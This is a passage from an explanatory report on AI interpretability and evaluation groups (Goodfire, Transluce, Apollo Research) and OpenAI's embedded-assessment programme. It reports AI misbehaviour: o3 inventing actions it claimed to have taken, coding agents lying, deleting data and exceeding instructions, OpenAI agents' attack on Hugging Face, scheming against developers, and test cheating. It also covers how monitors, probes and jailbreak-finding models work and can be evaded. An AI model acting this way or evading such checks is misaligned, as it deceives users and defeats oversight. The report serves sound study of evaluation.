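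McGrath said this was "highly unlikely", because developers would be "terrible customers" from a purely commercial point of view. There are very few of them, and each would want exclusive use of any useful technique, so the price would have to be enormous. At that price, a developer would have a strong reason to build the technology without Goodfire, and the work is close to what its own staff do best. Goodfire would also struggle to protect its methods, because it couldn't help build them into a developer's training software without revealing how they worked.

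Suppose four developers would each pay $50 million a year for a method (the numbers are invented). A developer that wanted exclusive use would have to pay about $200 million to make up for the three lost sales. For $40 million, it could instead hire 20 researchers at $2 million each to copy the method.

The critic doubted that integration would be hard, because the obvious product was a reward that includes a reading of the model's internals, which a developer could add late in training without rebuilding much. If the critic is right, the method is easier to sell than McGrath thought, but also easier to copy without paying.

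McGrath wouldn't promise never to sell to the leading developers, though such a promise might have satisfied the critic. He wanted to be able to sell them tools that monitor models in use, which he thought "almost certainly benign". He also mentioned techniques that help with alignment and improve capabilities only slightly, such as reducing hallucinations or controlling what a model learns from preference data. He said a training method that met his standards, if Goodfire ever found one, would be "worthless unless actually deployed when it counts", but admitted he hadn't worked out how that deployment would happen.

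These exceptions cover much of what Goodfire does, including the hallucination experiment and the later data debugging work. McGrath was therefore making a forecast about customers and promising to use his own judgment about what to sell them.

Another participant guessed that training with interpretability was only one of Goodfire's interests and not crucial to its profits, and McGrath confirmed this. The critic had heard the opposite from several people who had worked with Goodfire or knew its staff well. The critic's account is hearsay, and Goodfire doesn't publish a revenue breakdown that would settle the question.

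The critic took McGrath's answers as moderately good news, but predicted that a frontier developer would still get Goodfire's technology by buying the company after a period as a user or partner. Other founders had done well by building machine learning businesses in order to sell them to frontier developers. McGrath's own reasoning supports the prediction, since a developer that wants exclusive use of a technique and in-house expertise, and can afford an enormous price, can get both by buying the company.

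### Non-disparagement agreements and Liv Gorton

The critic also said Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise the company, and that some of these agreements were secret. McGrath replied "Fair". He didn't think it appropriate to discuss the details in public, but said Goodfire no longer had non-disparagement terms in its default paperwork. He accepted that this was an obstacle to trust and hoped that "our future actions will vouch for us".

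He didn't dispute the accusation, and "no longer" implies that the default paperwork once included such terms. He didn't say whether Goodfire released the people who had already signed, or whether it still asks for such terms in individual cases, such as when someone leaves with severance pay. Former employees are among the few people who could tell outsiders that Goodfire had broken a commitment. If an agreement is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a former employee is silent because of it or because there is nothing to report.

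In the same discussion, the critic linked to a post on X by Liv Gorton, a researcher who left Goodfire. The link doesn't establish whether she left over the plan to use interpretability in training, or whether she had signed one of the disputed agreements.

### OpenAI considers buying Goodfire

In November 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation.

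The critic had expected a partnership first and an acquisition later. Instead, OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, Goodfire stayed independent, and the two then agreed to work together. According to the reporting summarised in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't acquired. Mowshowitz leaves readers to judge Goodfire's motives.

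"More valuable" could refer to money or to doing good. Founders who cared only about money might refuse $5 billion if they expected the company to be worth $10 billion in two years. But the refusal also fits Eric Ho's 2025 argument that an interpretability company should stay outside the big AI companies. Anthropic, which owns part of Goodfire, had an obvious reason to dislike a sale to its main rival, but whether it had any influence is guesswork. It is also unclear how much Goodfire gave up, since a company can explore a purchase without making a formal offer.

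Even so, this is some of the best evidence in Goodfire's favour, because few companies that say they value their independence have had to choose between it and a sale at four times their last valuation.

OpenAI seems to have been interested in particular people as well as in software. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who is now at Goodfire. McGrath had expected developers to copy whatever Goodfire invented. Copying is harder when a developer is interested in a researcher whose ideas are unfinished or disputed, so the developer has more reason to buy the company or bring in its staff.

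### Four outside assessors

Goodfire's agreement is part of a larger programme of embedded assessment, in which outside researchers work inside an AI company, under agreed terms, to examine its models and safeguards. Support for the idea grew after details emerged of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic promised to bring in evaluators with the same access as employees, and on 12 September Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle is that assessors give the company time to fix problems before publishing them.

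On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities and risks of advanced models, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the models' internals.

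Depending on the task, assessors may get source code, training data, records from monitoring systems, and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training. They may also talk to some of the staff responsible. They can publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information.

Many safety researchers thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because employees can tell assessors what they have missed. She also objected that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

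Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, until OpenAI fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. In his view, embedded auditing can't do what it is meant to do if the auditors are merely "hired to do a specific job" and can't see what employees see. He thought Altman had promised too much and the company was quietly backing away from those promises.

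Two of the assessors also have reservations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo had argued for employee-equivalent access in September. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training".

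OpenAI answered that it was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that OpenAI expected its relationships with assessors to deepen. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI's response is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it doesn't explain why Altman described something much broader in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it and the partners are credible, but he concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

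### What Goodfire does at OpenAI

According to the announcement, Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI, where they will use its platform to analyse models' internals. OpenAI describes the main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns as the work progresses.

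Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI do its safety work, while Apollo and Transluce plan public reports that test whether that work is as good as it should be. Goodfire's help may well prevent more harm than those reports, but the public can't treat private advice to OpenAI as proof that its systems are safe.

It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI pays Goodfire for this work. Transluce says it accepts no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. In describing Goodfire's role, OpenAI doesn't say whether the work is paid. Mowshowitz writes that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, but he bases this on the kind of work and its intended audience, so his remark isn't evidence of payment.

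Goodfire would benefit commercially even without a fee. It can try its platform on models it could not otherwise access, and it can tell other customers that OpenAI's researchers use it. The arrangement also creates conflicts of interest. Goodfire has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which recently considered buying it, and one of Goodfire's investors competes with OpenAI. OpenAI's protocols for the programme have a section on disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods. Readers of Goodfire's findings would need to know what Goodfire disclosed.

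### Which assurances held

The agreement doesn't contradict McGrath's forecast about customers. One agreement doesn't make OpenAI a main customer, especially when nobody outside the two companies knows whether OpenAI is paying Goodfire. McGrath also didn't promise to avoid frontier developers, so signing an agreement with OpenAI didn't in itself break a promise.

But his reasons for the forecast look weaker than they did in February. He expected a leading developer to cut Goodfire out, but OpenAI considered paying billions for the company and then invited its researchers in. He also expected that Goodfire couldn't make such a deal without exposing its methods, and its researchers will presumably expose many of them by using Goodfire's platform inside OpenAI and explaining the results to OpenAI's staff. Either Goodfire found a way to protect its methods or it decided that the access was worth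 the risk.

Outsiders can't yet tell whether his condition for frontier training has held. The monitoring he called benign in February was of models already in use. Monitoring a training run is more delicate, because the developer gets the findings while it can still change the model.

For example, suppose a probe flags signs of cheating in 8% of a coding model's attempts halfway through training. OpenAI's researchers find and repair some badly written tests that reward cheating, and at the next checkpoint the probe flags 2%. They haven't trained the model on the probe's score, which McGrath said he wouldn't yet endorse, and the drop in cheating is probably real. But if they try ten different repairs and keep whichever produces the lowest figure, they are selecting for models that don't set off the probe, and some of the apparent improvement may be cheating that the probe misses. To find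 out, they would need a second detector that wasn't used to choose the repair.

"Monitoring" and "debugging" could both describe the first procedure, and "alignment" is broad enough to include training directly on the probe's score. To show that the condition held, Goodfire would have to publish how OpenAI used its readings and whether an independent tool confirmed the results. A public account of such training before anyone had solved the testing problem would be a clear reversal of McGrath's warnings in February and March.

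The commitment on self-improving superintelligence is the most in doubt, partly because McGrath never defined it. The agreement doesn't affect a promise that Goodfire won't build such a system itself, but work on OpenAI's training runs is hard to reconcile with a promise that also rules out helping a company that is trying to build one. The critic asked about this in February, and McGrath answered the question about customers without saying which promise he meant.

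He could argue that making a dangerous project safer isn't the same as working on it. That distinction is fair for a monitor that only raises alarms, but less convincing for debugging, since a training run with fewer faults tends to produce a model that is more capable as well as safer. The problem is also more pressing than it was in February. NPR reports that a recent assessment of Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development has made people in the field worry about how close the top companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself.

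Outsiders cannot check the statement about non-disparagement agreements. Goodfire could settle most of it by publishing its standard employment terms and releasing former staff from any such agreement they signed.

### Contract work, or the right place for the tools

The less flattering reading is that OpenAI has brought in expert help and calls it an assessment. OpenAI decides what to do about the findings, and the public sees only part of them. OpenAI also gets credit for outside scrutiny, though the arrangement mainly serves its own researchers. Korbak's description of people "hired to do a specific job" fits Goodfire better than the other three organisations. On this reading, the critic was roughly right in February about where the company was heading, even though the acquisition fell through.

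On the more favourable reading, Goodfire's tools now have a chance to catch dangers that arise before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also sabotage its successor while the company is still using it only internally. If this is right, outside tools need to run during training. Goodfire's findings also go straight to people who can change the model, whereas a public report only works if it persuades or embarrasses them.

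OpenAI has a great deal of influence over the largest risks, while most of Goodfire's earlier customers, such as Rakuten and Prima Mente, have little. If interpretability tools matter most at frontier developers, this agreement is probably more important than everything else Goodfire has sold, and a company that refused all such work on principle would have given up its best opportunity to reduce those risks.

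The two readings are compatible. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire is probably doing contract work and is glad that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability. If OpenAI's researchers take the findings seriously, the work could make its models safer even if outsiders learn very little about it. But an outsider who wants to know whether OpenAI's models are safe should give Goodfire's involvement much less weight than a critical report from an assessor that can publish one.

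The largest gap in Goodfire's record is that it still has no documented case of its tools changing what a frontier developer did. The agreement could fill that gap, but it was announced less than three weeks ago, so it is too early to expect a case. A convincing account would name the behaviour Goodfire found, describe what OpenAI changed, and report the results of checking the new model with a different tool.

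## Transluce: a nonprofit that shares its tools

Transluce, another of the assessors OpenAI has given access, has no investors to repay and publishes tools for others to use. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs an AI safety group at UC Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann, an interpretability researcher, launched it in October 2024, two months before Goodfire released Ember. Like Goodfire's founders, they thought people understood AI models far too poorly, but they expected public scrutiny, rather than sales, to spread better practice.

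### The founders' letter

Steinhardt and Schwettmann's launch letter for Transluce begins with a conflict of interest: the companies that decide whether a model is safe to release also make money by releasing it. Outsiders therefore need to be able to check the model with tools they can inspect themselves. These tools have to use AI because there is too much to check by hand. A model's activations run to megabytes of meaningless-looking numbers, and the number of possible prompts is practically endless.

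The founders planned for Transluce to first release its tools as open source and use them to analyse open-weight models in public, so that anyone could repeat the work and find mistakes in it. After this public vetting, Transluce would help frontier developers and governments bring their internal assessments up to the same standard. The goal was to "drive an industry standard for trustworthy AI".

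A standard like this spreads by reputation. Rakuten bought a privacy filter because it had a privacy problem, but a developer may not want to know how often its model lies, and no vendor can sell a tool for finding out to a developer that doesn't want to know. If outsiders test the model anyway with a respected public method, the developer has to explain the results, so it may prefer to find the problem first. But nobody has to comply with a public standard. A developer can praise it without changing anything, and doesn't have the added reason to use it that a customer has after paying for a tool.

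A reader of the letter objected that the public "will Goodhart any metric you hand over to it". Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being useful once people try to score well on it. The reader pointed out that an evaluator who runs a test as a service knows how many attempts a developer made. With an open tool, a developer could test 20 versions of a model in private and report only the one that passed. This resembles the critics' worry about Goodfire's training methods, and the letter doesn't address it. An evaluator could reduce the problem by publishing its software but keeping some of its test questions secret.

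### Describing 458,752 neurons

Transluce first built tools for looking inside models. Goodfire labelled the features of an SAE, but Transluce labelled neurons, the network's own basic units, each of which produces one number per token. OpenAI had tried this in 2023 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older model, but did worse than humans.

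In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues improved the method and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Goodfire later used for Rakuten's filter. They ran a large collection of chats and web pages through Llama and, for each neuron, kept the excerpts that activated it most. A language model then read 10 to 20 of these excerpts, with the most strongly activating words marked, and suggested what they had in common. It made 25 suggestions for each neuron, using varied selections of excerpts.

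To choose among them, the researchers used another model, called a simulator. It read a suggested description and some new text, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token, from 0 to 10. The description's score was the correlation between these predictions and the neuron's real activity, so a perfect description would score 1 and a useless one about 0. They kept the description with the highest score. They had also trained the model that wrote the suggestions on descriptions that had scored highest earlier, which improved its suggestions.

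One neuron activated on a notice to shareholders, a Russian sentence about datasets and an Italian one about black holes. Someone skimming these excerpts could easily conclude that it responded to technical information or official documents, but that description scored 0.01. The highest-scoring description, at 0.86, was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB".

The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, slightly better than the 0.55 for descriptions written by people. They cost about 4.6 cents per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the whole model, which a university lab can afford. But a score of 0.61 leaves a lot of each neuron's behaviour unexplained. The method also uses only a neuron's strongest responses, and Choi and colleagues found that the behaviour they wanted to understand sometimes depended on weaker ones. A single description also tends to be vague when a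 neuron responds to several unrelated things, a problem researchers had turned to SAEs partly to avoid. *NeuronScope* (2026) addresses it by writing a separate description for each meaning.

Monitor, an interface built on the descriptions, shows users which neurons influenced an answer and lets them turn groups of those neurons up or down. Suppose a model rates job applicants and seems to favour people who play golf. A user could look for neurons related to golf among those that influenced a rating, turn them off, and see whether the rating changed. Ember, a paid product, offered something very similar for a much larger Llama model.

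Transluce counted more than 12,000 downloads of its neuron descriptions by about the end of 2025. Interest in the models behind them seems to have faded. A 2026 Hugging Face listing showed 12 recent downloads of the model that writes the descriptions and three of the simulator. Transluce had updated neither since October 2024. The listing doesn't show how many people still use the finished descriptions.

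### Docent reads what agents write

Docent, Transluce's best-documented success with users, analyzes transcripts rather than activations. A transcript records what an AI agent wrote, which tools it used and what it got back. According to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, a single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. A person reading at normal speed would need about ten hours to read 200,000 tokens, and one evaluation can produce hundreds of transcripts.

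A Docent user can start with a question in plain English, such as why a new version of a model scores worse than the old one. The software first searches a database for the relevant runs, perhaps those on tasks that only the old version completed. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes the next steps. A language model reads each transcript separately and answers a specific question about it, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and why. Another step groups the answers by cause. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, the final report cites every run behind each claim. The model reading the transcripts can make mistakes, so a user can open the cited runs to check its claims.

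Docent is therefore an elaborate LLM judge. It works on closed models and can be used for a new question without training, but it can't detect anything a model computes and never writes down.

People use Docent to find broken test tasks, faults in the software around an agent, and unexpected behaviour. Broken tasks matter because an agent that finds the answer in a file will get a high score for an ability it may not have. Transluce says some users also monitor reinforcement learning with Docent to look for unwanted behaviour during training. As with Goodfire's tools, adjusting the training until the warnings stop may only teach the model to write less suspicious text.

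Governments also want to read transcripts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes a free tool for this, which it describes in *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. In the US, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built its own tools. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* reports that the centre used them to find and fix cases of cheating in its evaluations. So there is demand for such tools, but it will be hard to charge much for a product when a government gives away something similar.

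Users seem to want to know what their agents did and why they failed, and they can usually find this out faster from transcripts than from activations. Their demand is weak evidence of what safety will eventually require, because few people look for hidden deception until it has harmed them. In their letter, Steinhardt and Schwettmann promised a tool that could search for cases where features related to deception "are firing internally but are not present in the output". Docent can't run that search, which is the one that matters most for a model that conceals its intentions.

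Transluce still studies model internals, though. It has trained models to describe their own activations in words, and has uncovered unstated inferences that a model makes about users. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind praised both this work and Docent when he encouraged people to donate.

### Invented actions and rare behaviours

In April 2025 Transluce published its tests of a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Transluce found that o3 persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken to fulfil users' requests. For instance, an assistant that cannot run programs might report the results of running one. This is worse than an ordinary mistake because the user takes the invented action as evidence that the answer was checked.

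TechCrunch and Ars Technica covered the findings, and Transluce says its report got more views on social media than the official o3 release. In their letter, the founders expected influence to work roughly this way. OpenAI didn't have to buy anything for its users to learn about the flaw. But Transluce cites the attention as evidence of impact, not any change that OpenAI made to o3.

Transluce has also looked for behaviours too rare to show up in ordinary tests. Suppose a model encourages self-harm in one conversation out of 100,000. A test of 1,000 conversations would miss it 99% of the time, yet a service with 10 million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases. Transluce therefore uses reinforcement learning to train a second model, which it calls an investigator, to write realistic prompts that make the behaviour more likely. The method also estimates a minimum for how often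 and how strongly the behaviour occurs, according to 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, *3b1b Talent*.

The investigators found that some open-weight models tended to recommend self-harm to users. In another project, small specialised models found jailbreaks for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in every frontier system Transluce tested. A model that finds such jailbreaks would help attackers as much as testers, so Transluce can't sensibly be equally open with everything it makes.

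### Who uses Docent, and who pays

By about the end of 2025, more than 25 organisations had used Docent, according to Transluce's fundraising page on Manifund, a website for charitable projects. The listed users include the AI developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Thinking Machines, the safety groups METR, Redwood Research, Apollo and Palisade, and the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. The maintainers of SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark, have integrated Docent.

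Anthropic, a frontier developer, also used Docent in its safety analysis of Claude 4 before release, which puts Docent further along the adoption chain than Ember. The fundraising page has no information on what Anthropic found with Docent or whether it changed anything as a result.

Some users pay Transluce, which said that earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding and that it wanted to grow this into "a sustainable business". It works as a contractor for the European Union's AI Office, but publishes no list of paying customers. It says it received no money from frontier developers as organisations in 2025, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind apparently got Docent free that year. Being free probably helped Docent spread, but it also makes the two companies' use of it weaker evidence of how much they valued it than a large contract would have been.

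Donors supply most of the rest. Transluce wanted to raise $11 million for the year. It planned to spend 60% of that on expanding its research, including a tenfold increase in its computing budget, and 15% on evaluating new models and urgent risks. It hoped to raise $2 million of the total through Manifund, but Manifund's page for Steinhardt later showed $40,250, about 2% of that goal. Transluce was also raising money elsewhere, so this doesn't mean the whole campaign failed. But even the full $11 million would be about 7% of Goodfire's Series B round, which fits Eric Ho's argument that reliance on donors limits how fast a nonprofit can grow.

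### The independence policy

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, rules out funding that would give a donor editorial control or put any subject off limits. Transluce doesn't hold shares in AI developers. Transluce's employees, board members and contractors may not evaluate a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependent.

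Transluce may accept money from developers, including payment for evaluations, if it discloses this. It hadn't done any paid evaluations by the time of the update. When it publishes findings about a system, it must also disclose relevant conflicts of interest, including funding from the developer, the developer's close competitors or their employees.

Transluce disclosed that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The donations came without conditions and, unlike Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, gave the donors no share of the organisation. Still, more than a third of Transluce's revenue came from people who worked at two of the companies it most needs to examine. The share from people with ties to those companies may be higher, because the policy counts only donors who were employees when they gave.

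The donors can influence Transluce without asking for anything. Its staff know that some donors might not give again if it published a damning report on Anthropic. Others might give more, since people who donate to an independent evaluator presumably want it to be independent. No policy can determine how donors would react, but disclosure at least lets readers consider the possible influence when they read what Transluce publishes about Anthropic or Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI.

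Some nonprofits also limit how much they take from AI developers. FAR.AI caps revenue from for-profit developers at 10% of its total, according to *We are committed to transparency*. Transluce would have met that limit in 2025, because it received nothing from the companies themselves, but its policy sets no cap on future revenue from them. Barnes writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has not accepted payment from frontier developers for evaluations either, though it has to compete with them for staff.

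### Six weeks at OpenAI

Transluce's founders said in their 2024 letter that they would work with frontier developers last. Transluce tested o3 within six months of launching, but its pilot at OpenAI is much closer to the work the letter describes. In the pilot, Transluce will study how well OpenAI's own post-training alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

Under the terms Transluce published, its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December 2026. They can use a handful of models, including at least one available only inside the company, and read the models' unedited written reasoning. They can also see selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents that set out OpenAI's case for a model's safety. They may use some of their own tools.

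Transluce takes no fee, though OpenAI provides computing, devices and a temporary place to work. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If Transluce asks for more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

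Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, though Transluce can say publicly if the removals significantly affected its conclusions. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes that Transluce and OpenAI's executives fail to resolve.

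The ban on publishing results about internal models could matter a great deal, because dangers that arise before release, which Apollo wanted embedded evaluators to catch, are the most likely to stay private. Suppose OpenAI's evaluations catch nine out of ten known problems in a released model but only four out of ten in a more advanced internal one (invented numbers). The board committee would see both results, but the public would see only the result for the released model.

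Transluce openly acknowledges these limits, including its lack of employee-level access, and says the pilot can't replace other forms of public oversight. Developers can offer more access. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access.

The pilot can also be compared with conditions that Transluce helped promote. Transluce's *Governance* explains that Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. The forum also wrote AEF-1, the standard Transluce will use to document the pilot. In September the forum published an open letter on embedded evaluation. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no significant other business with the developer and no payment that depends on their findings.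 It also calls for openness about their methods, findings and access. The pilot does well on money and on openness about its terms, but it falls short on editorial control because Transluce can't choose to publish what it learns about an internal model.

### Donors, customers and access

As a nonprofit, Transluce has no valuation to justify to investors, unlike Goodfire, so it can spend months on a report that no company would buy. Its tests of o3 are an example, since few developers would pay an outsider to tell the public that their new model makes things up. Transluce tells donors that their money lets it put the public interest first "even when commercial incentives diverge".

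Transluce still has commercial incentives, because it wants earned revenue to support more of its work. The obvious customers for Docent are companies that build and test agents, and frontier developers do more of this than almost anyone. Transluce's policy would allow it to sell to them, but if those sales became significant, it would no longer meet the forum's condition for evaluating the same companies. It may therefore have to choose between selling to its best customers and evaluating them. Goodfire doesn't face this choice, because it can sell to frontier developers without giving up its main business.

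Transluce also needs access from developers, which donors can't buy. It could test o3 before release only because OpenAI let it. The current pilot is supposed to lead to a broader assessment in early 2027, but OpenAI will read the pilot's report before the terms of that assessment are certain. This gives an evaluator a reason to be gentle, even if it isn't being paid.

Public criticism evidently didn't end Transluce's relationship with OpenAI, which invited the nonprofit in about a year and a half after the embarrassing o3 report. Developers also signed a White House accord promising to work with outside evaluators, and they need credible ones to keep that promise. But the accord doesn't oblige OpenAI to choose Transluce again, and a developer with a choice of evaluators can favour the least troublesome.

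On its fundraising page, Transluce said it might fail by building "good tools that get user traction" without fundamentally changing how people understand AI systems. Docent already has users. The pilot will better test the founders' original idea, because OpenAI can accept Transluce's criticisms without changing its evaluations. To show that a public standard had changed private practice, Transluce would need to find a weakness in those evaluations, see OpenAI correct it, and be free to tell the public about both the weakness and the correction.

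## Apollo Research: an evaluator that began to sell a monitoring product

Apollo Research is already close to a choice that Transluce may one day face, between selling to AI developers and evaluating them. Apollo began in May 2023 as a nonprofit project that tested AI models for deception. It is now a company, and since February 2026 it has promoted Watcher, software that stops AI coding agents from doing damage. Some of those agents come from developers whose models Apollo assesses.

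### What became of the interpretability team

In a report on its first year, Apollo Research (2024) said its main concern was deceptively aligned AI, meaning models that seem to share their developers' aims while pursuing others. Apollo built tests for deception, advised governments and had an interpretability team. It wanted tests that look inside a model to become a "useful and eventually required tool" for assessing safety.

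The team published three papers that year. One proposed a new way to train SAEs. The usual method, which Goodfire later used for Ember, trains an SAE to make its approximation ĥ close to the activation h. But even a small error in ĥ can change the model's output a lot. Apollo's method replaces h with ĥ, runs the rest of the model, and trains the SAE to keep the output the same. This favours features that the model uses. The other two papers set out a new theory of how to interpret networks and tested a method based on it, with mostly negative results. Apollo admitted that it had tried the method on large models before it was sure of the results on toy models.

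Apollo also kept its interpretability work private for the first six months because it worried about helping others build more capable models. It later wrote that the lack of outside feedback had been a bigger drawback than it expected, and that it wasn't sure the decision had been right.

By the end of 2024 the team had moved on from SAEs. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) explains that finding a feature in a model's activations doesn't tell researchers how the model's weights compute it. The team therefore turned to parameter decomposition, which writes the weights as a sum of simple parts, W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ, so that any one input needs only a few of them. For example, if P₁ handled French grammar and P₂ handled addition, removing P₁ shouldn't change the model's answer to "17 + 25". The early results were encouraging, but only on toy models. The team also tested probes for deception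 and found them useful as one defence among several, though "not reliable enough on their own".

Apollo thought most interpretability research followed the same directions as the frontier developers' own. It wanted to be the organisation outside those companies that improved and attacked the field's methods, and it was looking for a large donor to pay for this. But by mid-2025 Lee Sharkey, who led the team, was working on weight-based methods at Goodfire. The two organisations were already connected through Tom McGrath, who was one of Apollo's three official advisers by April 2024, shortly before he co-founded Goodfire.

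Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes work on scheming (a model covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend), monitoring and governance. This suggests that interpretability is no longer a main programme at Apollo. So venture capital ended up paying for at least some of the independent research that Apollo had hoped donors would fund, although Sharkey may have had other reasons to move.

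### From donors to investors

Money was a problem for Apollo from the start. In its first year it had seven philanthropic funding sources and two commercial contracts, one apparently with the UK's AI Security Institute, which paid it to develop tests for deception. Its leaders spent much of their time raising money, and it lost some people to industry because it couldn't match industry salaries or make firm offers quickly enough. Large grants helped, including $2,178,700 described in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. But at the end of 2024 Apollo had enough money for about nine months and was still looking for donors who would commit seven-figure sums every year.

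At that point Apollo planned to move from its fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handled its finances, to a US nonprofit foundation that was ready to take over. A year later, on 20 January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation instead. It gave three reasons: demand for its research and evaluations was growing faster than a nonprofit could meet it, safety research needed to be much larger, and frontier AI safety would be a big market that Apollo wanted to help shape. Apollo didn't mention the trouble with fundraising, which probably mattered too.

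The venture firm 50Y led a seed round to fund the product work, while philanthropy still supports Apollo's governance work and some of its research. Apollo says it had told foundations that it might make this change and had discussed it publicly since 2023. The company also paid the nonprofit for the intellectual property it took over, at a price set by an outside valuation firm, because otherwise investors would have received donor-funded work for free.

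To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. It will reserve a second seat if the board grows to six. Either way, mission directors would hold a third of the seats, so the other directors could outvote them, and the announcement mentions no veto. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who, like McGrath, advised Apollo in 2024. Even if outvoted, he could make it harder for Apollo to take a bad decision quietly, particularly if he were willing to resign over it. Apollo said it was working on further safeguards.

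### What Watcher does

Apollo announced Watcher on 17 February 2026 with Tailscale, a networking software company. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) explains the product by describing coding agents that, in real use, lied to their users, introduced security holes, deleted data and went far beyond their instructions. A company with hundreds of agents can't have a person check everything they do, so it has to accept the risk or give up much of the benefit.

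Watcher runs alongside an AI agent and scores each action before it happens. Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up a slow database, and the agent decides to delete it and build a new one. Watcher should let the agent read the logs, then block the deletion and show the developer why. Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* lists leaked passwords and code pushed to a public repository among the things Watcher blocks. A companion tool, Watcher Analyze, searches past sessions for failures, and companies can add their own rules.

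Watcher works with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both normally run closed models, so Watcher can't read their activations. Apollo's research on monitoring relies on LLM judges. In Apollo's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), for example, researchers planted failures such as exposed credentials, unwanted deletions and ignored instructions in recorded coding sessions, then had 16 language models rate their severity from 1 to 10. Watcher's default settings draw on research into tens of thousands of real sessions and more than 40 kinds of failure.

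Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* reports that the software catches 93% of high-severity failures, wrongly flags less than 1% of harmless actions, and adds 3 to 5% to the cost of running an agent. A company that spends $1 million a year on agents would therefore pay another $30,000 to $50,000. Apollo also offers a cheaper, slightly less accurate version.

These figures are good, but they would still leave a busy company with missed failures and false alarms. Suppose its agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are serious failures. Watcher would stop about nine of those a day and miss nearly five a week. If it also wrongly flagged 0.5% of the harmless actions, it would raise about 500 false alarms a day, or more than 50 for each failure it caught. Developers who see that many may start approving everything. Apollo acknowledges this problem, writing that "security that slows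 you down gets circumvented".

It isn't clear who pays for Watcher. Apollo offers free and enterprise versions, and Tailscale's part in the launch doesn't show that it is a customer. Future Tools' directory entry *Watcher* (2026) describes the product as built on research trusted by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. That is a recommendation of Apollo's research and doesn't show that these companies buy Watcher.

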